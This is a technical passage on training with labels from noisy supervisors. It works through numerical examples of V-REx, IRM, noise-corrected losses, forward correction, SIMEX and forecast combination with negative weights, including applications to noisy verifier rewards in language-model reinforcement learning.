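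The likely reason is that Var(Y) includes both noise and the variation that the answer inherits from its causes. In the example on which Arjovsky and colleagues based the simulations, the causes vary more in some environments than in others. Subtracting Var(Y) can therefore give the correct student unequal corrected risks even where its raw risks were equal. A student that always gives the average answer has a risk of Var(Y), so its corrected risk is zero in every environment and it incurs no penalty.

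V-REx can work despite unequal noise. It beat IRM and ordinary training in the simulated robot tasks described in the previous section, where noise levels also varied. But those environments differed in other ways too, whereas supervisors who label the same questions differ only in their labels.

### Two supervisors with error rates of 10 and 30 per cent

Suppose two supervisors label a set of yes/no questions, half of which have "yes" as the true answer. The better supervisor is wrong on 10 per cent of the questions and the worse one on 30 per cent. Each errs at random, independently of the other. A student that always gives the true answer has a risk of 0.1 on the better supervisor's labels and 0.3 on the worse one's.

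By the weight formula from the previous section, the hidden V-REx weights at β = 20 are −1 on the better supervisor and 3 on the worse. Dividing by two so that they sum to one gives −0.5 and 1.5. The imaginary supervisor that they describe has an error rate of

1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

The extrapolation has gone the wrong way, past the worse supervisor. Swapping the two weights would reduce the error rate to zero. V-REx moves towards higher risk, which on Coloured MNIST was a sign that the misleading clue had weakened but here is a sign of a bad supervisor.

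At β = 20 the imaginary supervisor is wrong 40 per cent of the time. It is still right more often than not, so a student that can only choose between the true answer and its opposite should still choose the true one. At β = 30 the weights reach −1 and 2 and the imaginary supervisor is wrong exactly half the time, and above that it is wrong more often than right.

We can check this with a student that knows every answer but reverses a randomly chosen share q of them. Against a supervisor with error rate e, its risk is e + (1 − 2e)q, because a reversed answer creates a disagreement where the supervisor was right and removes one where the supervisor was wrong. The two risks are 0.1 + 0.8q and 0.3 + 0.4q. Reversing answers costs more agreement with the better supervisor, who had more correct answers to agree with, and so the gap closes. The V-REx objective is

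0.4 + 1.2q + β(0.1 − 0.2q)²,

and for β above 30 its minimum is at q = 0.5 − 15/β.

| β | Best share of answers to reverse | Risk against the better supervisor | Risk against the worse supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
| 1,000 | 0.485 | 0.488 | 0.494 |

At β = 100 the objective is 1.40 for the truthful student and 0.91 for one that deliberately gets 35 per cent of the questions wrong. As β grows, the student with the lowest objective approaches a coin toss, which disagrees with every supervisor half the time. The threshold above which reversing answers lowers the objective depends on how the objective is written. Krueger and colleagues use the sum of the risks in V-REx, while Xie and colleagues use the mean, which puts the threshold at β = 15.

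### Copying the worse supervisor's errors

A developer might notice a student that answers at random, but would find it harder to notice one that has learned the worse supervisor's mistakes. A student can learn those mistakes whenever they follow a pattern visible in the questions. For example, the worse supervisor might say "yes" to anything phrased confidently.

If the student copies a share c of the worse supervisor's errors and answers everything else correctly, it is wrong on 0.3c of the questions. Its risk against the worse supervisor falls to 0.3 − 0.3c, and its risk against the better one rises to 0.1 + 0.24c. The rise is slightly less steep than the fall because the better supervisor sometimes makes the same mistake by chance.

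The copier's two risks are equal at c = 0.2/0.54, or about 0.37. At that value it is wrong on 11 per cent of the questions, slightly more than the better supervisor, and its risk against each supervisor is 0.189. The truthful student's risks sum to 0.400 and the copier's to 0.378. Because the copier's risks have a lower sum and no variance, it scores better than the truthful student for every value of β, including zero.

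Ordinary training also rewards copying the worse supervisor's errors. With β = 0, the sum of the risks keeps falling until c = 1, so a student able to copy all of those errors would do so and be wrong on 30 per cent of the questions. V-REx improves such a student, because a large β brings c back down to 0.37, but it harms a student that hasn't yet begun to copy. At c = 0, the sum of the risks falls at a rate of 0.06 as c increases, and the penalty adds 0.054β to that rate, so at β = 20 the penalty's pull towards copying is 18 times as strong as that of ordinary training. A developer who stopped ordinary training before the student had picked up the errors would have got a better student than one who used V-REx to reach equal risks. Training on the better supervisor alone would also have avoided the problem, since nothing would then reward copying the worse one.

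This is the same failure as in the simulations, where the student could reconstruct the noise in the answer from the effect. Here it can reconstruct the errors in the labels from a pattern in the questions.

### Subtracting the noise floor

The proofs that equal risks identify the right student all assume that the noise has the same variance in every environment. A proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows where this assumption enters. It concerns the student's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the true causal predictor. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, risk and excess risk differ by a constant, so equalising one equalises the other. If the noise variance differs between environments, equalising the risks does not equalise the excess risks, which are the ones that should be equal.

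For yes/no questions the repair takes two steps. If the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's, its risk is e + (1 − 2e) × (its true error rate), as with the student that reverses answers. Subtracting the noise floor e and dividing by 1 − 2e therefore recovers the true error rate:

corrected risk = (risk − e) / (1 − 2e).

Subtraction alone would not be enough. It would leave the student that reverses answers with 0.8q and 0.4q, which are still unequal.

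| Student | Raw risks (better and worse supervisor) | Corrected risks |
|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and 0 |
| Reverses a share q of its answers | 0.1 + 0.8q and 0.3 + 0.4q | q and q |
| Copies a share c of the worse supervisor's errors | 0.1 + 0.24c and 0.3 − 0.3c | 0.3c and −0.75c |

The truthful student no longer incurs a penalty. Reversing answers raises both corrected risks equally, so it brings no benefit. Copying the worse supervisor gives the student a negative corrected risk against that supervisor, which is impossible for a real error rate, because the student agrees with the supervisor more than the truth does. The gap between the two corrected risks grows as c increases, so the penalty now discourages copying.

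However, the penalty has to be strong enough to limit copying of the worse supervisor's errors. The sum of the corrected risks is −0.45c, which rewards copying more than the raw sum did, because dividing by 0.4 magnifies the worse supervisor's contribution. With the penalty included, the best c is about 0.82/β, and no finite β brings it to zero. At β = 20, the student copies 4 per cent of those errors and is wrong on 1.2 per cent of the questions, well below the better supervisor's 10 per cent.

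The corrected penalty also extrapolates in the right direction. For a student with c = 0.2 at β = 20, the hidden weights on the corrected risks are 3.1 for the better supervisor and −1.1 for the worse, so a training step moves the student away from the worse supervisor's labels. As the copying fades, the weights settle at about 1.4 and 0.6. Both are positive, so the corrected penalty extrapolates only while there is copying to remove.

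The correction depends on knowing the supervisors' error rates. If the developer believes that the worse supervisor errs on 25 per cent of questions but the true figure is 30, the truthful student's corrected risks are 0 and 0.1, and the penalty again favours some copying. The two corrected risks become equal at c = 0.11, where the student is wrong on 3 per cent of the questions. The developer can't work out the error rates from the labels alone, because these two supervisors disagree on 34 per cent of the questions, and so would a pair with error rates of 5 and 32 per cent.

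The errors must also be independent. Suppose that, on 5 per cent of questions, both supervisors are wrong for the same reason. A student that copies those shared errors has raw risks of 0.05 and 0.25 and corrected risks of about −0.06 and −0.13. Both corrected risks are better than the truthful student's and they are close together, so their variance does little to reveal the copying. At β = 20 the best-scoring such student copies all the shared errors.

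Numerical estimates are easier to correct, provided that each supervisor's errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value. With squared loss, it is enough to subtract the noise floor, without dividing. Subtracting Var(Y), the baseline that failed in the simulations, would also work. If the true weights of some parcels have a variance of 25 and the two supervisors' errors have variances of 1 and 9, their labels have variances of 26 and 34. The truthful student's corrected risks are then 1 − 26 and 9 − 34, which are both −25. This works because both supervisors label the same parcels, so the part of Var(Y) that isn't noise is the same for each. Subtracting Var(Y) would not help with the yes/no questions, because both supervisors say "yes" half the time, so their labels have the same variance however many errors they make.

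### Methods that tolerate unequal noise

IRM did far better than REx in the noisy simulations because it compares best predictions between environments instead of risks. For squared loss, the best prediction is the average label. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise in the label to vary between environments because this doesn't change the best prediction. If two supervisors' estimates scatter around the true weight, one by 1 kg and the other by 3 kg, their average label for every parcel is the same, so a model that predicts the true weight passes IRM's test.

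Noise doesn't affect IRM's condition when the errors average out, but flipped yes/no labels don't average out. When the true answer is "yes", the better supervisor says so 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 70 per cent. The best decision is "yes" in both cases, but the best probability differs, and IRM's condition concerns the probability. Suppose some feature of the questions indicates a "yes" with probability p. The better supervisor then says "yes" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p and the worse one with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. These are equal only at p = 0.5, so if the errors are random, the only features that meet the condition are those that carry no information about the answer.

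Finding the right student also does not guarantee its performance. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the predictor IRM looks for has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments, including unseen ones. The proof assumes that the label has the same variance around its average in every environment, but the variances for the two supervisors here are 0.09 and 0.21, so the proof does not apply.

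*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a penalty designed for environments with different noise. The method, ICorr, keeps the form of V-REx but penalises the variance of the covariance between the student's output and the label instead of the variance of the risks. Noise that is unrelated to the student's output increases the risk but leaves the covariance unchanged.

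The first test used a two-feature version of Coloured MNIST. With clean inputs and a very strong penalty, V-REx found the ideal student, which had a loss of 0.18. When the inputs in the two environments had different amounts of noise, V-REx produced a student that always answers zero, with a loss of 0.50, while ICorr stayed at 0.18. The second test used Coloured MNIST itself, with noise added to the images in one training environment and clean images for testing. These are the average accuracies over 100 runs, in per cent.

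| Method | Both training environments clean | One training environment noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 36.9 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 43.2 |
| ICorr | 68.3 | 53.7 |

ICorr was clearly the best of the four under noise, though its average was only just above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its best run reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for V-REx's best.

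In these experiments the noise differed between environments in the images but not in the labels. With supervisors, the labels are what differ in noise, and whether ICorr helps depends on the type of label. It should help with numerical estimates, because errors unrelated to the truth don't affect the covariance. If the labels are yes/no, coded as 1 and −1, and the student says "yes" half the time, the covariance is 1 − 2 × risk. Its variance is four times the variance of the risks, so ICorr is V-REx with a different β and favours the same copier. The truthful student's covariances are 0.8 and 0.4. Making them equal requires dividing each by 1 − 2e, where e is the supervisor's error rate, so the error rates must again be known.

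Another approach estimates the noise floor from the data. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) define a student's regret in an environment as its risk minus the lowest risk that any available student could achieve there. They then minimise the largest regret, whereas worst-group training minimises the largest risk. IRM is related, since it can be read as minimising average risk while keeping the regret in every environment small.

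The example has two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student must choose a single estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk on the constant source | Risk on the coin-toss source | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better compromise than 0.6. Minimax regret gives 0.3, but worst-group training gives 0.6 because it puts nearly all its weight on the coin toss, where most of the risk is unavoidable.

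Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours worst-group training. One student has risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second. But if a third student could achieve zero risk in the first environment, both students would have their largest regret there, and minimax regret would favour the first student because its risk in that environment is very slightly lower. Regret-based methods can also be hard to compute. According to *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), with several sources they become NP-hard once the developer adds general constraints describing what is known about the target. The paper proposes a reward-based objective that also reduces the influence of unequal noise and is easier to compute.

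Regret is useful to a developer who doesn't know how good the supervisors are, because calculating it doesn't require their error rates. The developer can train a separate student on each supervisor's labels and use that student's risk as the floor. If the supervisors' errors are random, a student minimises its risk against either supervisor by giving the correct answers, so the floors come out at the correct values, 0.1 and 0.3.

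The method goes wrong if the errors follow a pattern, because a student trained only on the worse supervisor's labels can then learn to copy all of its errors, which lowers the estimated floor from 0.3 to zero. A student that copies a share c of the errors then has regrets of 0.24c and 0.3 − 0.3c, and the larger of the two is smallest at c = 0.56. That student is wrong on 17 per cent of the questions, compared with 11 per cent for the copier that V-REx favours when β is large.

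## Labels with known error rates: extrapolating to an error-free supervisor

V-REx put its extra weight on the worse of two supervisors because it was not given their error rates. A developer who knows the error rates can calculate the weights directly. If the errors are random, one value of λ reproduces the labels of a supervisor who never errs.

Let p be the probability that the true answer to a yes/no question is "yes", given everything the student can see. A supervisor with error rate e says "yes" correctly with probability (1 − e)p and by mistake with probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives

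probability of a "yes" label = p + e(1 − 2p).

For any one question this is a straight line in e, and at e = 0 its height is p. Two supervisors with error rates e₁ and e₂ supply two points on the line, which is enough to extend it to zero. The imaginary supervisor with weights λ and 1 − λ has an error rate of λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂, which is zero when

λ = e₂ / (e₂ − e₁).

For error rates of 10 and 30 per cent, λ is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and the extrapolated error rate is 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0. The same λ works for every question, however clear or doubtful the answer.

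| True probability of "yes" | Better supervisor | Worse supervisor | Extrapolated, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The required λ depends only on the ratio of the error rates. Here the weaker supervisor makes mistakes three times as often, so λ = 1.5. The parcel example in the first section required the same λ because the weaker supervisor's mistakes were three times as large.

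A single λ is not enough if supervisors err at different rates on questions whose true answer is "yes" and questions whose true answer is "no". Suppose the better supervisor is wrong on 10 per cent of both, while the worse one is wrong on 30 per cent of the "yes" questions and 20 per cent of the "no" questions. Reaching zero error then requires λ = 1.5 for the "yes" questions and λ = 2 for the "no" questions.

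### One supervisor and its mirror image

The second supervisor doesn't have to exist. Reversing every label from a supervisor with error rate e creates another with error rate 1 − e, and the formula then gives λ = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e). The student minimises

[(1 − e) × loss against the label − e × loss against the opposite label] / (1 − 2e).

This is the unbiased loss that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They derived it differently, by looking for a loss whose average over the random errors equals the loss against the true answer. With e = 0.1, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. If the true answer is "yes", the label is "yes" nine times in ten, so the loss against "yes" has an average weight of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The loss against "no" has an average weight of 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

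Their version also covers unequal error rates. If the supervisor labels a share a of the true "yes" questions "no", and a share b of the true "no" questions "yes", the corrected loss for a "yes" label is

[(1 − b) × loss against "yes" − a × loss against "no"] / (1 − a − b),

and for a "no" label a and b change places, as do the two losses.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane that a straight line could separate. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random, the student still classified 98.5 per cent of points correctly. It did worse on real data. On a standard dataset called Heart, its accuracy was 83 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, but only 57 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 56 per cent.

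### What researchers use now

More recent work on noisy labels mostly avoids negative weights. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the unbiased loss out of its main analysis because that loss is numerically unstable, and studies forward correction instead. Forward correction adds the supervisor's errors to the student's prediction rather than removing them from the labels. If the student gives "yes" a probability of s, forward correction predicts a "yes" label with probability e + (1 − 2e)s and compares this prediction with the supervisor's label. The predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data the best student gives the true probabilities.

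With limited data, the method can fail even when the error rates are exactly right. Feng and colleagues gave it the true rates and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with different shares of the labels randomised. Test accuracy rose early in training, then fell to the level of a network trained with no correction. The cause is memorisation. If the network sees one label per image and can fit each separately, the best fit to a "yes" label is s = 1, whether or not the label is correct.

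| Method | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8 | 79.4 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 42.9 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 76.0 |
| Forward correction, frozen pretrained network | 88.1 | 87.3 | 82.5 |

DivideMix is a sample-selection method that uses the size of the loss to pick out labels that are probably wrong, and it needs no error rates. In the last row, Feng and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network and blended pairs of images, which makes memorisation difficult. In that setup, forward correction beat DivideMix at the highest noise level but clearly lost at the other two.

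*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) adds another adjustment to forward correction, and *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) corrects the labels themselves during training.

Researchers have recently applied the unbiased loss to language-model training. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier is a supervisor that makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. The paper tests an unbiased correction of the reward and a forward correction. Both beat uncorrected training, and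 the forward version learned faster and was more robust to heavy noise.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) used the unbiased correction with a reward model that accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39 per cent of right ones. The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent.

### The price of an exact answer

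Extrapolation removes the supervisors' average error but magnifies the random scatter in their labels. If the developer estimates each supervisor's share of "yes" labels from a separate sample, and the samples have equal size and variance, the variance of the weighted sum is λ² + (1 − λ)² times that of one sample. For λ = 1.5 this is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, so the developer needs 2.5 times as many labels from each supervisor to match the precision of the better supervisor's labels alone. Correlated errors change this figure, as the next section explains. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the supervisors become more alike.

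| Error rates | λ | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| 10% and 30% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% and 30% | 3 | 13 |
| 25% and 30% | 6 | 61 |

The one-supervisor version multiplies each label's variance by 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. This factor is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. The added variance helps explain the poor result on Heart.

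Mistakes in the assumed error rates also distort the extrapolation. Suppose the true rates are 10 and 30 per cent, but the developer believes that the better supervisor's rate is 5 per cent. Then λ is 1.2 and the imaginary supervisor still errs 6 per cent of the time. If the developer believes it is 15 per cent, λ is 2 and the imaginary supervisor's error rate is −10 per cent. A certain "yes" then gets a probability of 1.1, which is as far from the truth as the better supervisor's 0.9. In this example, any λ between 1 and 2 brings the average closer to the truth than copying the better supervisor would, so the developer has some room for error. But overestimating the better supervisor's error rate by 5 percentage points is enough to remove the benefit.

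As the previous section showed, two supervisors' labels don't determine their error rates, so a developer usually has to check a sample against correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 problems for this, a fifth of their training set, and altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. Even so, their theory guarantees the quantity they divide by, one minus the sum of the two error rates, only to within about 20 per cent. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the rate of wrongly rejected answers during training by having a small language model recheck the rejections.

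The third cost arises with cross-entropy, also called log loss. As the first section noted, it has no minimum when an extrapolated target exceeds 1, and sampling error alone can produce such a target. Suppose each supervisor labels 20 similar questions, and the better one says "yes" to 19 and the worse one to 14. The extrapolated probability of "yes" is 1.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 1.075, which leaves −0.075 for "no". A student that gives "yes" a probability of s then has a loss of

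−1.075 log s + 0.075 log(1 − s).

The second term falls without limit as s approaches 1, so training pushes the student towards unlimited confidence, possibly because of sampling noise. The usual remedy is to clip the target, here by replacing 1.075 with 1 or slightly less.

Clipping has to come after averaging. In the one-supervisor version with e = 0.1, a "yes" label becomes a target of 1.125 and a "no" label becomes −0.125. Clipping these targets individually turns them back into 1 and 0, the original labels with all their errors. Clipping an average does less harm but still introduces some bias. When the true probability is 1, sampling error puts some averages above 1 and some below, and clipping lowers only those above 1.

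Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, clip the risk instead of the target. They train a classifier from two piles of unlabelled images, knowing only that one pile is 60 per cent positive and the other 40. Weighting the piles by 3 and −2 reproduces a pile of only positives, since 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1. (The formula for λ gives the same weights if we treat every image as labelled "positive", so that the piles have error rates of 40 and 60 per cent.) When they trained neural networks this way, test error began to rise at about the time the weighted training risk fell below zero, which is impossible for a real average of non-negative losses.

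Their correction computes the extrapolated risk separately for the positive and negative classes, and replaces any value below zero with zero or its absolute value. This reduced the overfitting substantially. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) uses the same two corrections on a related problem and proves that the bias they introduce shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

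### Adding noise in order to remove it

The formula for λ relies on the label probabilities being linear in the error rate. Many quantities estimated from noisy data are not linear, and often nobody has a formula for how noise affects them. Simulation extrapolation, or SIMEX, finds the relationship by experiment. Cook and Stefanski (1994) introduced it in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* for numerical measurements with errors of known variance.

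The analyst adds random noise to the data at several levels and recalculates the estimate many times at each level, averaging the results to reduce the effect of chance. The analyst then fits a curve to show how the average estimate changes as noise increases, and extrapolates it back past the original data to the point where total noise would be zero. This is equivalent to creating worse supervisors by adding random errors to a real one's labels. Because the worse supervisors differ from the original only in random noise, the direction from worse to better is clear, but any systematic error in the original remains in the result.

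Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, adapted SIMEX to labels, adding noise by flipping some of them at random. Suppose the true answer to every question in a batch is "yes" and the supervisor has an error rate of 20 per cent. Flipping a random 20 per cent of the supervisor's labels raises the error rate to 32 per cent, not 40, because some flips correct mistakes.

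| Rounds of error | Error rate | Share of "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the supervisor's own) | 20% | 0.800 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.680 |
| 3 | 39.2% | 0.608 |

A straight line fitted to these shares against the number of rounds gives 0.888 at zero rounds, and a quadratic through the same points gives 0.968. The correct value is 1. The quadratic's value is an affine combination of the three shares, with weights 3, −3 and 1. When the shares are plotted against the error rate instead, they lie exactly on a straight line that reaches 1 at an error rate of zero. The developer could therefore have used the formula for λ here and skipped the simulation.

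The choice of curve matters more when no such formula is available. *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX* (Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre, 2006) reports simulated studies of 1,000 people in which a yes/no outcome depended on one yes/no factor, with a true coefficient of 1. The simulations flipped 20 per cent of the outcomes and estimated the error rates from a separate sample of 100 people. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter and is calculated from the other two columns.

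| Estimate | Average | Standard error | Typical distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From true outcomes | 0.996 | 0.136 | 0.14 |
| From flipped outcomes, no correction | 0.570 | 0.132 | 0.45 |
| SIMEX, quadratic curve | 0.899 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| SIMEX, log-linear curve | 0.971 | 0.271 | 0.27 |

The log-linear curve removes more of the bias, but the quadratic is slightly closer to the truth in a typical study because its estimates scatter less. *Simulation-Extrapolation* (Stefanski and Cook, 1993), a companion to the original paper, had already noted that quadratic curves tend to correct too little, and that a little undercorrection helps when the aim is a small mean squared error. For the same reason, a λ somewhat below e₂/(e₂ − e₁) is preferable when labels are scarce.

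*A simulation-free extrapolation method for misspecified models with errors-in-variables in epidemiological studies* (2025) presents a successor to SIMEX that uses no simulated noise and estimates the misclassification rates as part of the method.

### The best decision was already right

Exact extrapolation improves a student's probabilities, but for random yes/no errors it doesn't improve its best decisions. If e is below one half, p + e(1 − 2p) is above one half exactly when p is. The most probable label is therefore the most probable true answer, whichever supervisor it comes from. On questions with a definite answer, a student that learned the better supervisor's probabilities perfectly would say "yes" or "no" correctly every time. It would beat its 90-per-cent-accurate supervisor by ten points with λ = 1, and λ = 1.5 could add nothing. (Supervisors who are wrong more often than right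 are a different matter, which a later section takes up.)

In Natarajan and colleagues' own experiments, label noise reduced accuracy only slightly, so a correction had little to recover. On the two-dimensional "banana" benchmark, a classifier with no correction for noise scored 90.8 per cent with clean labels, 90.6 with 20 per cent of them flipped and 88.5 with 40 per cent flipped. They also found that giving their method the wrong error rates usually made little difference to accuracy. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) partly explains why. When the loss simply counts wrong answers and both kinds of label error are equally common, the corrected loss is a rescaled and shifted copy of the original, so the same students score best under both.

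The probabilities themselves can still be useful. If a developer wants the student to act only when it is at least 95 per cent sure, a student trained on the better supervisor's labels will never act, because its confidence is at most 90 per cent. Feng and colleagues found that forward correction improved the match between confidence and accuracy more than it improved accuracy, in students that had not memorised their labels.

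Label errors change the student's decisions when the two kinds of error have different rates. If a supervisor misses 30 per cent of true "yes" answers and wrongly says "yes" to 10 per cent of the others, a student trained on the raw labels says "yes" only when the true probability of "yes" is above 67 per cent. The unbiased loss moves this threshold back to 50 per cent. A second method from Natarajan and colleagues does the same without negative weights, by counting mistakes on "yes" labels one and a half times as heavily as mistakes on "no" labels.

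The language-model results fit the same pattern. El Mansouri and colleagues got their gain from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent with an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward. After that subtraction, their correction only multiplies every reward by the same number, about 1.7. This strengthens the learning signal relative to a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but doesn't change which answers the signal favours.

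Their other algorithm, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels the multiplication, so the plain correction should have had no effect. But accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 per cent with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that the correction also needs an adjusted divisor. With that change, accuracy reached 79.1 and 75.2 per cent. However, two procedures that should be equivalent differed by nearly four points, so the gains of about three points may also be due to chance.

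The argument that random errors leave the best decision unchanged assumes that the student has learned the label probabilities accurately, and noise makes that harder. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the related prediction that verifier errors slow a language model's learning without changing its final performance. The experiments trained two small models on school mathematics with deliberately corrupted rewards. Using more computation, by increasing the number of attempts per problem, did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise.

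## Combining forecasts with negative weights

Economists and weather forecasters often have several numerical forecasts of unequal quality and want one that is better than any of them. In 1969, J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger worked out which weights give the combined forecast the smallest squared error. Their formula gives the weaker forecast a negative weight when the forecasts' errors move together closely enough. The same formula can combine numerical labels from several supervisors into a training target for the student.

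### The correlation condition

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the better forecast's errors, σ_w that of the weaker forecast's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. With weights λ and 1 − λ, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

λ²σ_b² + (1 − λ)²σ_w² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρσ_bσ_w.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the Bates–Granger weight, which Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, take as their starting point:

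λ = (σ_w² − ρσ_bσ_w) / (σ_b² + σ_w² − 2ρσ_bσ_w).

Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves σ_b(ρσ_w − σ_b) above the same denominator. The denominator is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The best λ is therefore above 1, and the weaker forecast deserves a negative weight, exactly when

ρ > σ_b / σ_w.

If the error sizes are 1 and 2, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 for a negative weight to help. The last column of the table shows the results for a developer who always uses λ = 1.57, the best value for a correlation of 0.9.

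| Correlation of errors | Best λ | Mean squared error at best λ | Mean squared error at λ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.18 |

The better forecast alone has a mean squared error of 1. Extrapolation nearly halves this error when the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, but the same λ almost triples it when the correlation is 0.3.

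The occasions when the better forecast is 1 too high show why the threshold is where it is. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecast is then 1.8 too high on average. The better forecast therefore usually lies between the weaker one and the truth, so moving away from the weaker one helps. At a correlation of 0.3, the weaker forecast is 0.6 too high on average, so it tends to be on the same side of the better forecast as the truth. The combination should then move towards it, even though it is less accurate overall.

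A weaker forecast is also useless if it is just the better forecast with unrelated noise added, because the correlation is then exactly σ_b/σ_w and the best λ is 1. Extrapolation helps only when the weaker forecaster makes the better one's mistakes on a larger scale.

Biased forecasts can meet the condition even when their random errors are unrelated. In the parcel example, where one estimate was 1 kg too high and the other 3 kg too high, the best λ was 1.5. If each estimator also had independent random errors of about 1 kg, the best λ would fall to 1.17. Random yes/no errors can also push the best λ above 1, because they bias both average labels towards one half.

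### The quality gap and the disagreement

The formula for λ can be rearranged to separate what a developer can observe from what only true answers reveal. Let D be the average squared difference between the two forecasts, and let the quality gap be the weaker forecast's mean squared error minus the better one's. Then

λ = ½ + quality gap / 2D.

So λ is above 1 when the quality gap is larger than D. With error sizes of 1 and 2, the gap is 4 − 1 = 3. At a correlation of 0.9, D is 1.4, so λ is 0.5 + 3/2.8 = 1.57. At a correlation of 0.3, D is 3.8 and λ is 0.89. This version also holds for biased forecasts.

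The developer can measure D on unlabelled questions, but needs true answers to measure the quality gap. Knowing which forecaster is better isn't enough, because that only shows that λ should be above one half.

In Bates and Granger's own example, the best weights were both positive. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly errors of its two forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had a mean squared error of 150. From the monthly figures, D is about 168, so the best λ is about 0.53. The correlation between the errors was about 0.56, and forecasts this close in quality would need a correlation above 0.98 for a negative weight to be best.

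### Errors that every forecaster makes

No choice of λ removes an error c that both forecasters share, because λc + (1 − λ)c = c, as the parcel example showed. If the forecasts with error sizes of 1 and 2 are also both 1 too high, combining them at a correlation of 0.9 gives a mean squared error of 1.54 instead of 0.54. When the forecasters' own errors are perfectly correlated, λ = 2 removes those errors, but the shared error leaves a mean squared error of 1.

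Shared error can also make extrapolation look more promising than it is. Suppose the forecasters' own errors, of sizes 1 and 2, are unrelated, but both forecasts also contain a fluctuating shared error of size 3. The correlation between the total errors is then 0.79, which seems high. But the shared error also raises the total error sizes to 3.16 and 3.61, which raises the threshold to 0.88. The best λ is still 0.8, the same as without the shared error.

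This matters for language models, which may share many errors. Li and Cai cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli on panels of language models used as judges, titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". The number of effective votes doesn't show whether the weaker judges exaggerate the better ones' mistakes, which would favour extrapolation, or whether they all make the same mistakes to the same degree.

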